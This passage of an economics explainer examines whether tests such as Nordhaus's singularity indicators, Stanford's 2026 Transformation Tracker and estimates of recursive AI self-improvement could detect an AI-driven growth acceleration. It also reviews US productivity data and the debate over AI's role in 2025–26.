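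Information capital, meaning information-processing equipment and intellectual property, rose from 4.6% of the value of all private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. At that growth rate, the share would reach 80% around 2150. But most of the increase came before 1990, and at the rate since then, reaching 80% would take more than four centuries. Computers' share fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012 because their prices fell faster than the quantity in use increased.

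Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics missed an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus tested this by looking for signs of it in other industries. If better software lets an airline use its planes more efficiently, and statisticians underestimate how much the software has improved, then total factor productivity (TFP) will appear to rise faster in air transport. He found no general acceleration across industries after 2000. Makers of computers and electronics averaged TFP growth of 7.6% a year from 1987 to 2014, while no other industry exceeded 3%.

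This check can't detect improvements in products that consumers buy directly, which made up about a quarter of information-technology purchases in 2002, or roughly 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates in his draft that underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower measured national productivity growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. An error of that size would matter to someone studying the slowdown after 2005, but it could not hide the start of growth at 20% a year.

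### A distant singularity or a failed model?

A negative result could mean that a singularity is far away, or that it would come about in a way the model leaves out. Nordhaus drew the first conclusion. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about growth driven by intelligent machines, put more emphasis on the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted that four of six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates of the elasticity, which he counted separately, were below one. He wrote that this was far from the only possible model of a singularity but "sets a good standard for future efforts", and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

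Hanson's count differs from the published one because Nordhaus changed the tests. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that two of seven indicators in an early draft pointed towards a singularity. That draft appears to be Nordhaus (2015). Its tests included whether capital goods prices were falling quickly and whether wage growth was accelerating, according to the list in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion. The 2017 draft replaced those two tests with the test for hidden productivity growth.

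The tests also overlap, so the four failures are not independent evidence. A commenter in the forum discussion grouped them into two findings: productivity growth was not accelerating, and the trends in capital and information technology would take a century or more to reach the required levels. They accepted both as evidence against an early singularity, but thought Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change the economy.

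### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a tracker based on Nordhaus's approach, with monthly updates. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose early research on the returns to computers had supported Greenspan's optimism, directs the lab. The tracker was first called the Takeoff Tracker and then renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines a transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but in far less time.

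The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It omits the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to estimate promptly and consistently, and hidden productivity growth, for which no regularly updated figures exist. The lab hopes to add hidden productivity growth through its own project on benefits that GDP misses. The lab also omits the capital-output ratio because it disagrees with Nordhaus about which way the ratio should move.

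The lab added other measures to make twelve indicators, which had these readings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong |
| Capital share in electronics, including its supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest capital share in any industry, including its supply chain | Neutral |
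| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The two supply-chain measures could reveal a transformation that starts in one industry. Suppose a chip maker pays 40% of its revenue to owners of capital, 20% to workers and 40% to suppliers, and half of what the suppliers receive ultimately goes to capital. Capital's share of each dollar spent on chips is then 60%. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines without any human labour in the supply chain. In the American data, the share for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

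The lab judges whether a reading is unusual using a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial histories to estimate how much a series varies by chance. It first fits a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for unusual values that persist. It then generates an artificial history from this model and estimates the trend again, to account for uncertainty about the trend. Finally, it simulates the years after 2019, assuming that the series varies around its 2010 trend level and does not keep rising or falling.

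The lab repeats this many times and compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated values. An average at or above the 80th percentile of those values counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against transformation, and anything in between is neutral.

Because the lab holds the trend at its 2010 level, a series that has risen steadily for decades will eventually count as strong evidence even if its growth never changes. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a persistent trend towards more capital or software as evidence in itself. But its notes describe both series with strong readings as continuing their "historical upward trend", so neither reading shows a structural break. The two series also belong to the two tests that Nordhaus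 found positive with data from the early 2010s.

Some mild readings would appear by chance. If the economy were not transforming and every series varied around its 2010 level as the model assumes, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile. On average, two or three of the twelve would reach it; six did in July. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach it only about 2% of the time. But several measure nearly the same thing, which makes a cluster of high readings more likely.

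The reading for the real interest rate moved from neutral to mild in July. No other indicator's reading had changed since the launch. The lab concluded in July that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and its overview page, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), repeats this conclusion.

### Should the capital-output ratio rise or fall?

Nordhaus counted the slow fall in capital relative to output as evidence against a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks this ratio might rise at first, if some kinds of capital spread before automation has raised output much, but expects it to fall eventually as each unit of capital produces more and more.

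Much of the disagreement comes from measuring capital in two ways. Nordhaus was thinking of effective capital, A × K, which counts a computer that is twice as good as twice as much capital. While labour still limits production, doubling effective capital less than doubles output, so the ratio of effective capital to output rises. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, the ratio rises about 80-fold as the capital share goes from one-third to 80%. Even on this measure, the ratio does not accelerate forever, because it levels off as labour stops mattering.

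If capital is instead measured by the resources people have invested in it, which is K without the adjustment for quality, the model's equation for capital growth requires the ratio of capital to output to fall. With a fixed saving rate, capital can grow faster only if each unit of it produces more output. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital growth of 3% a year requires a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. For capital to grow by 20% a year, the stock must be worth only 0.8 years of output.

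Official figures lie between the two measures, because statisticians adjust for some improvements in quality and miss others. If they adjusted for all of them, the official ratio would behave like effective capital and rise, as Nordhaus expected, whereas with no adjustment it would fall. The small decline in the American data is therefore weak evidence for or against a singularity. Without this test, Nordhaus's results are two positive, two negative and one ambiguous.

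### Other routes to a singularity

In Nordhaus's model, a singularity requires capital to be a good substitute for labour across the whole economy. Newer models drop this requirement by dividing work into tasks that capital can take over one at a time.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that output depends on many tasks, which may be strong complements, so that doing more of one adds little output without more of the others. Within each task, however, capital can fully replace labour, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Doing a task produces data, which improves AI at that task and sometimes at related ones. As AI improves, firms automate more tasks, and more production generates more data.

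With a fixed amount of capital, this process eventually slows, and people keep doing a shrinking set of tasks for a long time. But if the economy can invest some of its output in more capital, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. This result is more extreme than in Nordhaus's model, where the growth rate rises without limit but output is still finite at every date.

Farboodi and colleagues point out that capital and labour need not be good substitutes across the whole economy at any point on the way to a singularity. An estimated elasticity below one describes how firms combine capital and labour given the tasks they have automated so far, not how quickly they will automate the rest. In the long run, wages stagnate in Farboodi and colleagues' model but soar in Nordhaus's. Someone waiting for wage growth to accelerate, as in the 2015 version of the tests, could therefore miss an explosion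 in output.

A singularity could also come from research. Nordhaus described an older kind of model in which people spend a fixed share λ of output on inventing:

increase in knowledge per year = (λ × output)^β

If β is above one, doubling research spending more than doubles the knowledge it produces, and growth accelerates without limit. Output in his simplified version depends only on knowledge and labour, so growth can accelerate without the capital share rising first. He set this route aside because productivity growth had not accelerated and because the equation assumes that research does not have diminishing returns.

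Nordhaus also considered a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which firms automate old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better than machines. He thought superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. None of his six tests measures how fast tasks are automated or created.

These alternatives also cast doubt on the 80% capital share that Nordhaus used to date a singularity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, which leaves capital with about 55%, still far below Nordhaus's threshold. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

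Explosive growth is not necessarily likely just because a model allows it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep advancing explosively but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable to expect, which would still be more than twice the 1.8% a year that CBO projects through 2036.

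## Could these tests detect an acceleration that begins late in the 2020s?

A negative result is good evidence against an acceleration only if the test would probably have detected one. Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker could easily miss a modest rise in productivity growth, or a larger change that is still building up in investment and profits. They can give advance warning of an acceleration that begins after the data end only if something else in the data changes first.

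### An acceleration already under way

The usual test for a break splits the data at some date, fits a model to each part and checks whether two models fit much better than one. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews showed how to do this when the date is unknown. Researchers run the test at every possible date, keep the strongest result and compare it with a stricter threshold, because the strongest of many results will look strong even if nothing has changed.

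These thresholds are accurate only with plenty of observations on both sides of the break, so most researchers follow Andrews's advice and don't test for breaks in the first and last 15% of the sample. American quarterly productivity figures start in 1947, so with data to mid-2026, researchers who follow this rule can test for breaks no later than about mid-2014. They could not test for a break at the start of 2028 until about 2042.

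To see how the test performs closer to the end of the data, van Norden generated 10,000 artificial series without a break, modelled on the manufacturing data that Bruce Hansen used in 2001. A test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time when it skipped the last 15% of the data, and 8.6% of the time when it skipped only the last 5%, as Hansen's did. Hansen's result still held after correcting for this. Starting the sample later does not solve the problem. With ten years of monthly data, the false-alarm rate was about 9% even when the test skipped 20% at each end, because so few observations came after the latest break dates it considered.

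Andrews proposed a different test for recent breaks in 2003. It works like this:

1. Choose a suspected date, with m observations after it.
2. Fit one model to the whole sample and calculate its errors for those last m observations.
3. Turn the errors into a score. If the model is just a constant average, the score is m × (average error)² ÷ the usual variance of the errors.
4. Calculate the same score for every run of m observations before the suspected date. The break is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the earlier runs score as high.

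If growth over eight quarters averages 1.4 points more than the model predicts, and quarterly growth typically varies by 1.7 points at annual rates, the score is 8 × (1.4 ÷ 1.7)², or about 5.4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, only about 2% of ordinary two-year periods would score that high.

Van Norden measured this test's power by inserting breaks into thousands of artificial series based on Canadian output per worker, which normally grew by 1.4% a year.

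| Lasting rise in growth | Chance of detection after five years | Time until detection is at least 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 40% to 50% | about five years |
| 1.4 points | about 90% | one and a half to two years |
| 2.8 points | about 100% | less than a year |

If AI had raised productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points at the start of 2025, a test with this much power would probably still not detect it at the end of 2028. If the rise were 2.8 points, the test would probably detect it within the first year.

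Tests would do worse in practice, because van Norden always used the true date of the break. The test also assumes that growth is equally volatile throughout the sample. Canadian growth became about half as volatile after 1987, and without a correction, the volatile early years would have made unusual growth later on look like normal variation. The large swings of 2020 could have the same effect on American data.

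Van Norden then ran the test on each quarterly edition of the Canadian data from 1990 to 2009. Most of the apparent breaks turned up in recessions, and many soon vanished. Strong evidence of a change in early 1999 disappeared entirely when statisticians revised GDP in May 2002. More often, revisions created evidence of a break several years after the event. Once he allowed for the number of dates he had searched, only two episodes were still significant, in early 2001 and late 2008.

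### A build-up that shows first in other figures

Nordhaus wrote in his 2017 draft that, before a singularity, the shift of nearly all income to capital "will flash warning signals" and leave people time to prepare. His model does produce such signals, but they are weak at first.

He published his simulation as a chart, without yearly figures, so the table only approximates it. The approximation uses his settings for technology, labour and the elasticity of substitution, with an assumed saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and a starting capital share of one-third.

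| Year | Capital share | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 6% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% |
| 30 | 57% | 11% |
| 40 | 67% | 15% |
| 48 | 75% | 20% |

Growth rises by only about 1.2 percentage points in the first decade. If annual noise is 1.5 points, a test for a rising trend has about an 11% chance of detecting the acceleration after ten years and about a 70% chance after twenty. The capital share is a better early indicator, since it rises by 7 points in the first decade.

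Even this overstates how much warning an economy like America's would get. The simulation assumes that all capital improves by 10% a year, so output grows by 5% a year from the start. If instead capital receives 40% of income, effective capital grows by 5% a year and labour grows by 0.5%, output grows by 2.3% a year. Over the next decade, the capital share rises by about 2 percentage points and growth by about 0.1 percentage points. No test could detect so small a change in growth, and many other things could move the capital share by 2 points.

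Today's figures would still be reassuring if a singularity had to follow the simulated path, in which growth takes another 38 years to reach 20% after the capital share passes 40%. The wait is that long mainly because the elasticity of substitution is only slightly above one and never changes. For the capital share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to increase sixfold. With an elasticity of 1.25, this requires about 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker. For the rise to happen within five years, effective capital per worker would have to increase sixfold every year.

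With an elasticity of 2, the same rise in the capital share requires only 36 times as much effective capital per worker, which would take a little over five years if that capital doubled every year. Nordhaus's estimates of the elasticity reflect only the work that firms had automated when he made them, so they wouldn't help forecasters anticipate an abrupt increase caused by AI.

### Would AI research give an earlier warning?

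AI could speed up its own development before it changed national income much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or chips. In the simplest version of their model, this happens when

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

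They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. With these values, AI progress is self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

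Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, so the actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. They concluded in September 2026 that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so, because the gain per point has been rising.

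This negative result is weak evidence because an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity rose by a third over the first eight points and then tripled over the next eight, the average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last eight would be almost 15% a point.

The threshold is also uncertain. In their illustrations, Li and colleagues set the return to research at 1.386, following a working paper by Alan Chan and others, and quote an estimate with a 90% range of 0.727 to 2.094. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a return of 1.386 lowers the threshold from 15% to 11%, and the 90% range gives thresholds from 7% to 21%. A gain of 9% could therefore be above or below the threshold.

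Li and colleagues also calculated how soon an ideal observer could tell an acceleration from steady progress. In their model of randomly timed improvements, steady progress means that the average rate of arrival never changes, and acceleration means that each improvement raises it by a fixed percentage. The observer records the exact time of the first n improvements and then makes a single decision. To keep the risk of a false alarm and the risk of a miss both at 5%, the observer needs about

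n ≈ 3.19 ÷ ℓ^(2/3)

improvements. Here ℓ is the amount that each one adds to the natural logarithm of the rate, and the approximation is best when ℓ is small. Each improvement adds to the gap between the steady and the accelerating rate, so later observations are much more informative than early ones. A record twice as long contains roughly eight times as much evidence.

The time left when the observer decides depends on the size of the improvements. In the examples below, AI capability initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. "Time left" is the expected time until capability becomes infinite in the model, which could not happen in reality.

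| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected months until the decision | Expected months left | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

The observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half the expected time left if AI advances in many small steps, but with only about 9% left if each improvement doubles capability.

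Li and colleagues deliberately made the observer's task easy by assuming that the observer knows the original rate, how strongly each improvement would speed up the next, and that any acceleration began with the first improvement. They expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. With doublings, that would mean waiting for about 14, when only about 2% of the expected time is left. Their result does not cover an acceleration that begins at an unknown date, which is the situation economists face. Checking after every improvement, as any real monitor would, also requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms.

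A warning helps only if it leaves time to act. In the doubling example, suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready. It has to start preparing while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. The first doubling takes only 4.5 months on average, so the government would be too late from the beginning.

### An acceleration that begins after the data end

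An acceleration in 2029 cannot affect growth figures for 2026. A test on the earlier data can say something about it only if accelerations tend to have precursors and the test would have found them. Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should then change someone's mind:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of a null if an acceleration is coming ÷ chance of a null if it is not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that growth will accelerate sharply in 2029, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing. If the test would miss a coming acceleration 90% of the time, the null result lowers the probability only to 19%. If it would miss one 20% of the time, the probability falls to 5%.

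| Chance of a null if an acceleration is coming | Probability after a null, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 19% | 49% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% |

The 90% figure is plausible for tests of growth itself. Suppose early traces already appear in the data in one in ten scenarios where growth accelerates in 2029, and the test detects those traces half the time. With a 5% false positive rate, the chance of a null result is then about 90% (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95). To lower that chance to 20%, nearly nine in ten scenarios would have to leave early traces, and the test would have to detect them nine times out of ten.

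Nordhaus's data end in about 2015, before most of today's AI existed. His results are good evidence that the computers in use then were not causing a singularity, but they should barely affect anyone's estimate for 2029. More recent data are more likely to contain precursors of an acceleration, so the value of a null result depends largely on whether precursors should be expected.

### Would growth rise gradually first?

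In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubled in two years. He argued that somewhat weaker AI would come before very powerful AI and would already be valuable enough to change the economy.

Christiano's four-year doubling would give little advance warning to someone watching for 20% growth, because an economy that doubles in four years is already growing by 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold. It would warn that growth might soon reach 100% a year. The eight-year doubling would come earlier, but it still requires average growth of about 9%.

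Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that GDP is a poor guide to when powerful AI will arrive, because the most important events could happen before output accelerates. Firms need time to adopt a new technology, and an AI company may get more out of its best systems by using them for research than by selling them. One sign of such internal use is OpenAI's statement in July 2026, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such work adds little to GDP at the time.

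Cunningham and colleagues also show how AI research could accelerate without economic output accelerating too. They separate the narrow skills that help improve algorithms from the broad skills that most of the economy needs. Progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, could speed itself up while AI remained much less useful for other work. GDP figures would then correctly show no change in the economy, but this wouldn't be evidence against an acceleration in AI research.

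Official figures can also understate growth while firms are preparing to use a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms spend heavily on retraining staff, redesigning work and building up data. Statisticians count the hours that go into this, but mostly don't count the results as output, so measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later, when the earlier work pays off.

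If this uncounted investment rose from 1% to 3% of output over two years, measured growth would be about 1 percentage point a year too low, enough to hide an acceleration like the one in the late 1990s. But it could not hide growth of 20%, because making 20% growth look like 2% would require uncounted investment to rise by about 15% of output in a single year.

Investment and the capital share are more likely to move early. Companies have to build data centres and power supplies before AI can do much of the world's work, and investors can pay for these before the revenue arrives. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI developers' budgets already depend more on investors' expectations than on current sales. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects capital's share of costs, especially the share of computers and software, to rise throughout a transformation. It also expects interest rates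 to rise before the transformation, because people who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save.

The 1990s offer evidence both for and against treating investment as an early signal of faster productivity growth. Orders for high-tech equipment began rising in 1993, about two years before productivity growth did, but they were still strong in 2000, when the boom was nearly over. High investment shows that investors expect a large return, and they can be wrong. Low investment would be more informative, at least about an acceleration that needs a lot of new equipment.

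### What would make a null result in 2028 informative?

A null result in 2028 would be strong evidence against an acceleration only if it came from indicators that should have moved by then. The Stanford lab chose mostly direct measures of AI's economic impact, not leading indicators, and has set no target readings for 2028. Still, some of its indicators, together with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, suggest what to look for.

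| Indicator | Reading in 2028 that would count against an acceleration in 2029 | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation and information-processing equipment | Both back in the neutral range or lower | Much better software running on existing chips |
| Capital share in electronics, including its supply chain | Still flat | An acceleration that begins in research or office work |
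| Ten-year real interest rate | Back in the neutral range or lower | An acceleration that investors do not expect |
| Gain in research effort per point of AI capability | Below about 7% | Progress driven by more chips, not better algorithms |
| Output and productivity growth | Close to average | Any sudden start |

A gain below 7%, the low end of the range for the threshold, would be fairly good evidence that AI progress was not sustaining itself, if the estimate covered only the latest models and did not rely on engineers' impressions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much each increase in capability adds to productivity. AI companies would also have to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, which they mostly don't do now.

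The overall capital share and the share of software and research in business capital would be less useful. Both have long been rising, and the lab measures them against 2010, so in 2028 they will probably still count as strong evidence of transformation, whether or not growth accelerates in 2029.

Several indicators below the lab's threshold for mild evidence are a stronger sign than one that no acceleration is approaching, but only if they measure different things. If nothing has changed, each indicator has about an 80% chance of staying below the threshold. Suppose that chance would be 50% shortly before an acceleration. One indicator below the threshold then lowers a 20% probability of an approaching acceleration to about 14%, and three independent ones lower it to about 6%. But electricity generation, computer equipment and interest rates could all rise because of the same data-centre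 boom. If they always moved together, all three would provide no more evidence than one.

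## What do current data and forecasts say about a new acceleration?

American labour productivity has grown faster since the end of 2019 than it did in the 2010s. Economists disagree about whether this is a new trend and whether AI has contributed to it.

### The latest figures

The table takes productivity data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) release *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and GDP data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity and labour-share figures cover businesses outside farming.

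| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% at an annual rate | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Productivity growth, third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% at an annual rate | highest since the third quarter of 2020 |
| Productivity growth over the year to that quarter | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Productivity growth since the end of 2019 | 2.3% a year | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
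| Labour's share of output | 52.7% | lowest since records began in 1947 |

A single quarter of 4.9% productivity growth means little because quarterly figures are erratic. The annual figure of 2.4% is more useful. That rate is ordinary by postwar standards and looks fast only compared with the slow years before 2020.

The gains were also uneven. Output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing.

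GDP growth was partly a rebound from a weak period. It was only 0.2% at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, when the government shut down (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Over the four quarters to September 2026, it averaged a little over 2%. The Atlanta Federal Reserve's running estimate for the following quarter was 2.9% (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*).

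Labour's share fell because pay did not keep up with output and prices. An hour of work cost employers 4.2% more than a year earlier and produced 2.4% more, so labour cost per unit of output rose by 1.8%. Prices rose faster than that, and the difference went to profits. Nordhaus expected labour's share to fall before any singularity, but it was already falling before modern AI existed.

All these figures may be revised again. BEA first estimated third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4%, and BLS first estimated productivity growth at 3.6%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter GDP growth at 1.5%, and its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised that to 2.2%.

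### Is AI behind the faster growth?

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's gains had become visible in national data. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing. Brynjolfsson concluded that firms were moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend.

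Part of the case for a surge soon weakened. When Brynjolfsson wrote, forecasters estimated that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The official figure is now 0.2%. That difference lowers output at the end of the year by about 0.9%, and average output for 2025 by about 0.2%. His estimate for the whole year may therefore have been only slightly too high, but the economy entered 2026 with much less momentum than it had seemed to have.

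Others read the data as he did. The economist Alex Imas at first saw no sign of AI in the aggregate figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Stephen Brown, of the consultancy Capital Economics, pointed to information and communication firms, whose output rose in late 2025 while their employment fell.

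Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, looked at much the same data that February and saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). He thought that competition between AI developers was pushing prices for users towards zero, and that any large economic gain would therefore have to come from the firms that use AI.

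The most detailed case against an AI boom is *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Luck notes that output per hour can rise because output grows faster or because hours grow more slowly. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022. Over roughly the same period, annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, while output growth barely changed.

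He thinks firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover sooner than it did, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. This would raise productivity for a while without any new technology.

Slower growth in hours does not explain the faster productivity growth on its own. If labour receives two-thirds of income, a slowdown of 1.3 percentage points in labour growth should lower output growth by about 0.9 points. Output growth hardly fell, even though capital was also growing more slowly, so something else must have offset both slowdowns. Luck's explanation works only if the missing hours had been producing very little.

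He offers two kinds of evidence that they had been. The San Francisco Federal Reserve publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. It grew by only 0.07% over the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. One year of TFP data is weak evidence, though, because annual figures are noisy and statisticians revise them heavily.

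Luck also compared industries and found that those that had held on to the most surplus workers through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries would cut back on labour or where productivity accelerated. One of the six used data from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

His industry productivity data end in 2024, before many firms used AI intensively, so they can't show what happened in 2025 or 2026. The Kansas City Federal Reserve's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) had a slightly different result. It found that industries that had adopted more AI did have faster productivity growth, but that this explained little of the national increase, most of which came from a few industries.

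The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that most of the increase in productivity growth came before generative AI spread. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, almost three years into the period for which BLS reports 2.3% growth. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects later, because it is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to other inventions. Chad Syverson (2026) makes a similar case in a paper for the think tank EIG.

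Executives' accounts suggest that AI was not yet saving much labour in 2026. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives attributed most of the gains from AI to new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, and thought the gains were larger than measured. If they are right about the source of the gains, AI is unlikely to explain slow growth in hours worked.

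Luck's argument fits the years up to 2025 better than the latest quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours did not change, so the productivity gain came from higher output. But output grew by only 2.6% over the full year, which is not an acceleration like that of the late 1990s.

### How much comes from building data centres?

AI can raise GDP before it raises its users' productivity, because spending on data centres, computers and software counts as investment. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in BEA's first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%.

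These figures overstate what the spending adds to American output. GDP includes only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on imported chips, GDP rises by only $40 million. Imports of AI equipment surged in the third quarter. Data centres also drew resources away from house building, which fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. Consumer spending grew at 3.8%, so AI investment was not the only source of growth.

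Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on AI equipment made in America goes from 2% to 3% of GDP in one year, it adds about one percentage point to growth that year. If spending then stays at 3%, it adds almost nothing the next year, and if it drops back to 2%, it subtracts about a point. Only a technology that keeps raising what workers and machines can produce would change the trend growth rate.

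A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note proposes monitoring this difference. It found in July that share prices had reacted strongly to AI news, while data on output and jobs showed "limited signs of broad-based transformation". The Stanford tracker gave a similar result that month. Fortune (2026) described workers as having more AI tools than their employers had learned to use well.

Inflation is another reason for caution. It stayed low during the late-1990s boom, but in October 2026 consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, or 3.3% without food and energy. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components enough to raise overall inflation. So far AI may have added more to demand than to what the economy can supply.

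### How long until the data settle it?

The table shows how many years of data a test needs under three readings of the American data. It uses the earlier formula, n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)², with noise (σ) of 1.5 points.

| Reading | Shift | Assumed start | Years of data needed | Reliable by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson: 1.4% to 2.7% | 1.3 points | start of 2025 | 10 | 2035 |
| CSIS's figures: 1.3% to 2.4% | 1.1 points | end of 2022 | 15 | 2037 |
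| BLS: 1.5% to 2.3% | 0.8 points | end of 2019 | 28 | 2047 |

The evidence so far is weak by this standard. If the trend were still 1.3%, there would be about a 16% chance of seeing an average at least as far from it as 2.4% over nearly four years.

Economists could reject Luck's hoarding explanation much sooner, because firms can release surplus workers only once. Productivity has grown by 2.4% a year instead of 1.3% since the end of 2022, so firms now need about 4% fewer hours to produce the same output than they would have on the old trend. They could plausibly have had that much labour to spare. If growth continues at 2.4% until the end of 2028, the figure will be almost 7%, and Luck's explanation would require firms to have been wasting about one hour in fifteen. Two more years of strong growth would make that hard to believe, while a return to about 1.3% as hiring recovers would support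 the explanation.

Neither outcome would show whether AI was responsible. Determining that requires detailed data by industry, and in 2026 the latest figures covered 2024. On the same schedule, statisticians will publish figures for 2027 in about 2029.

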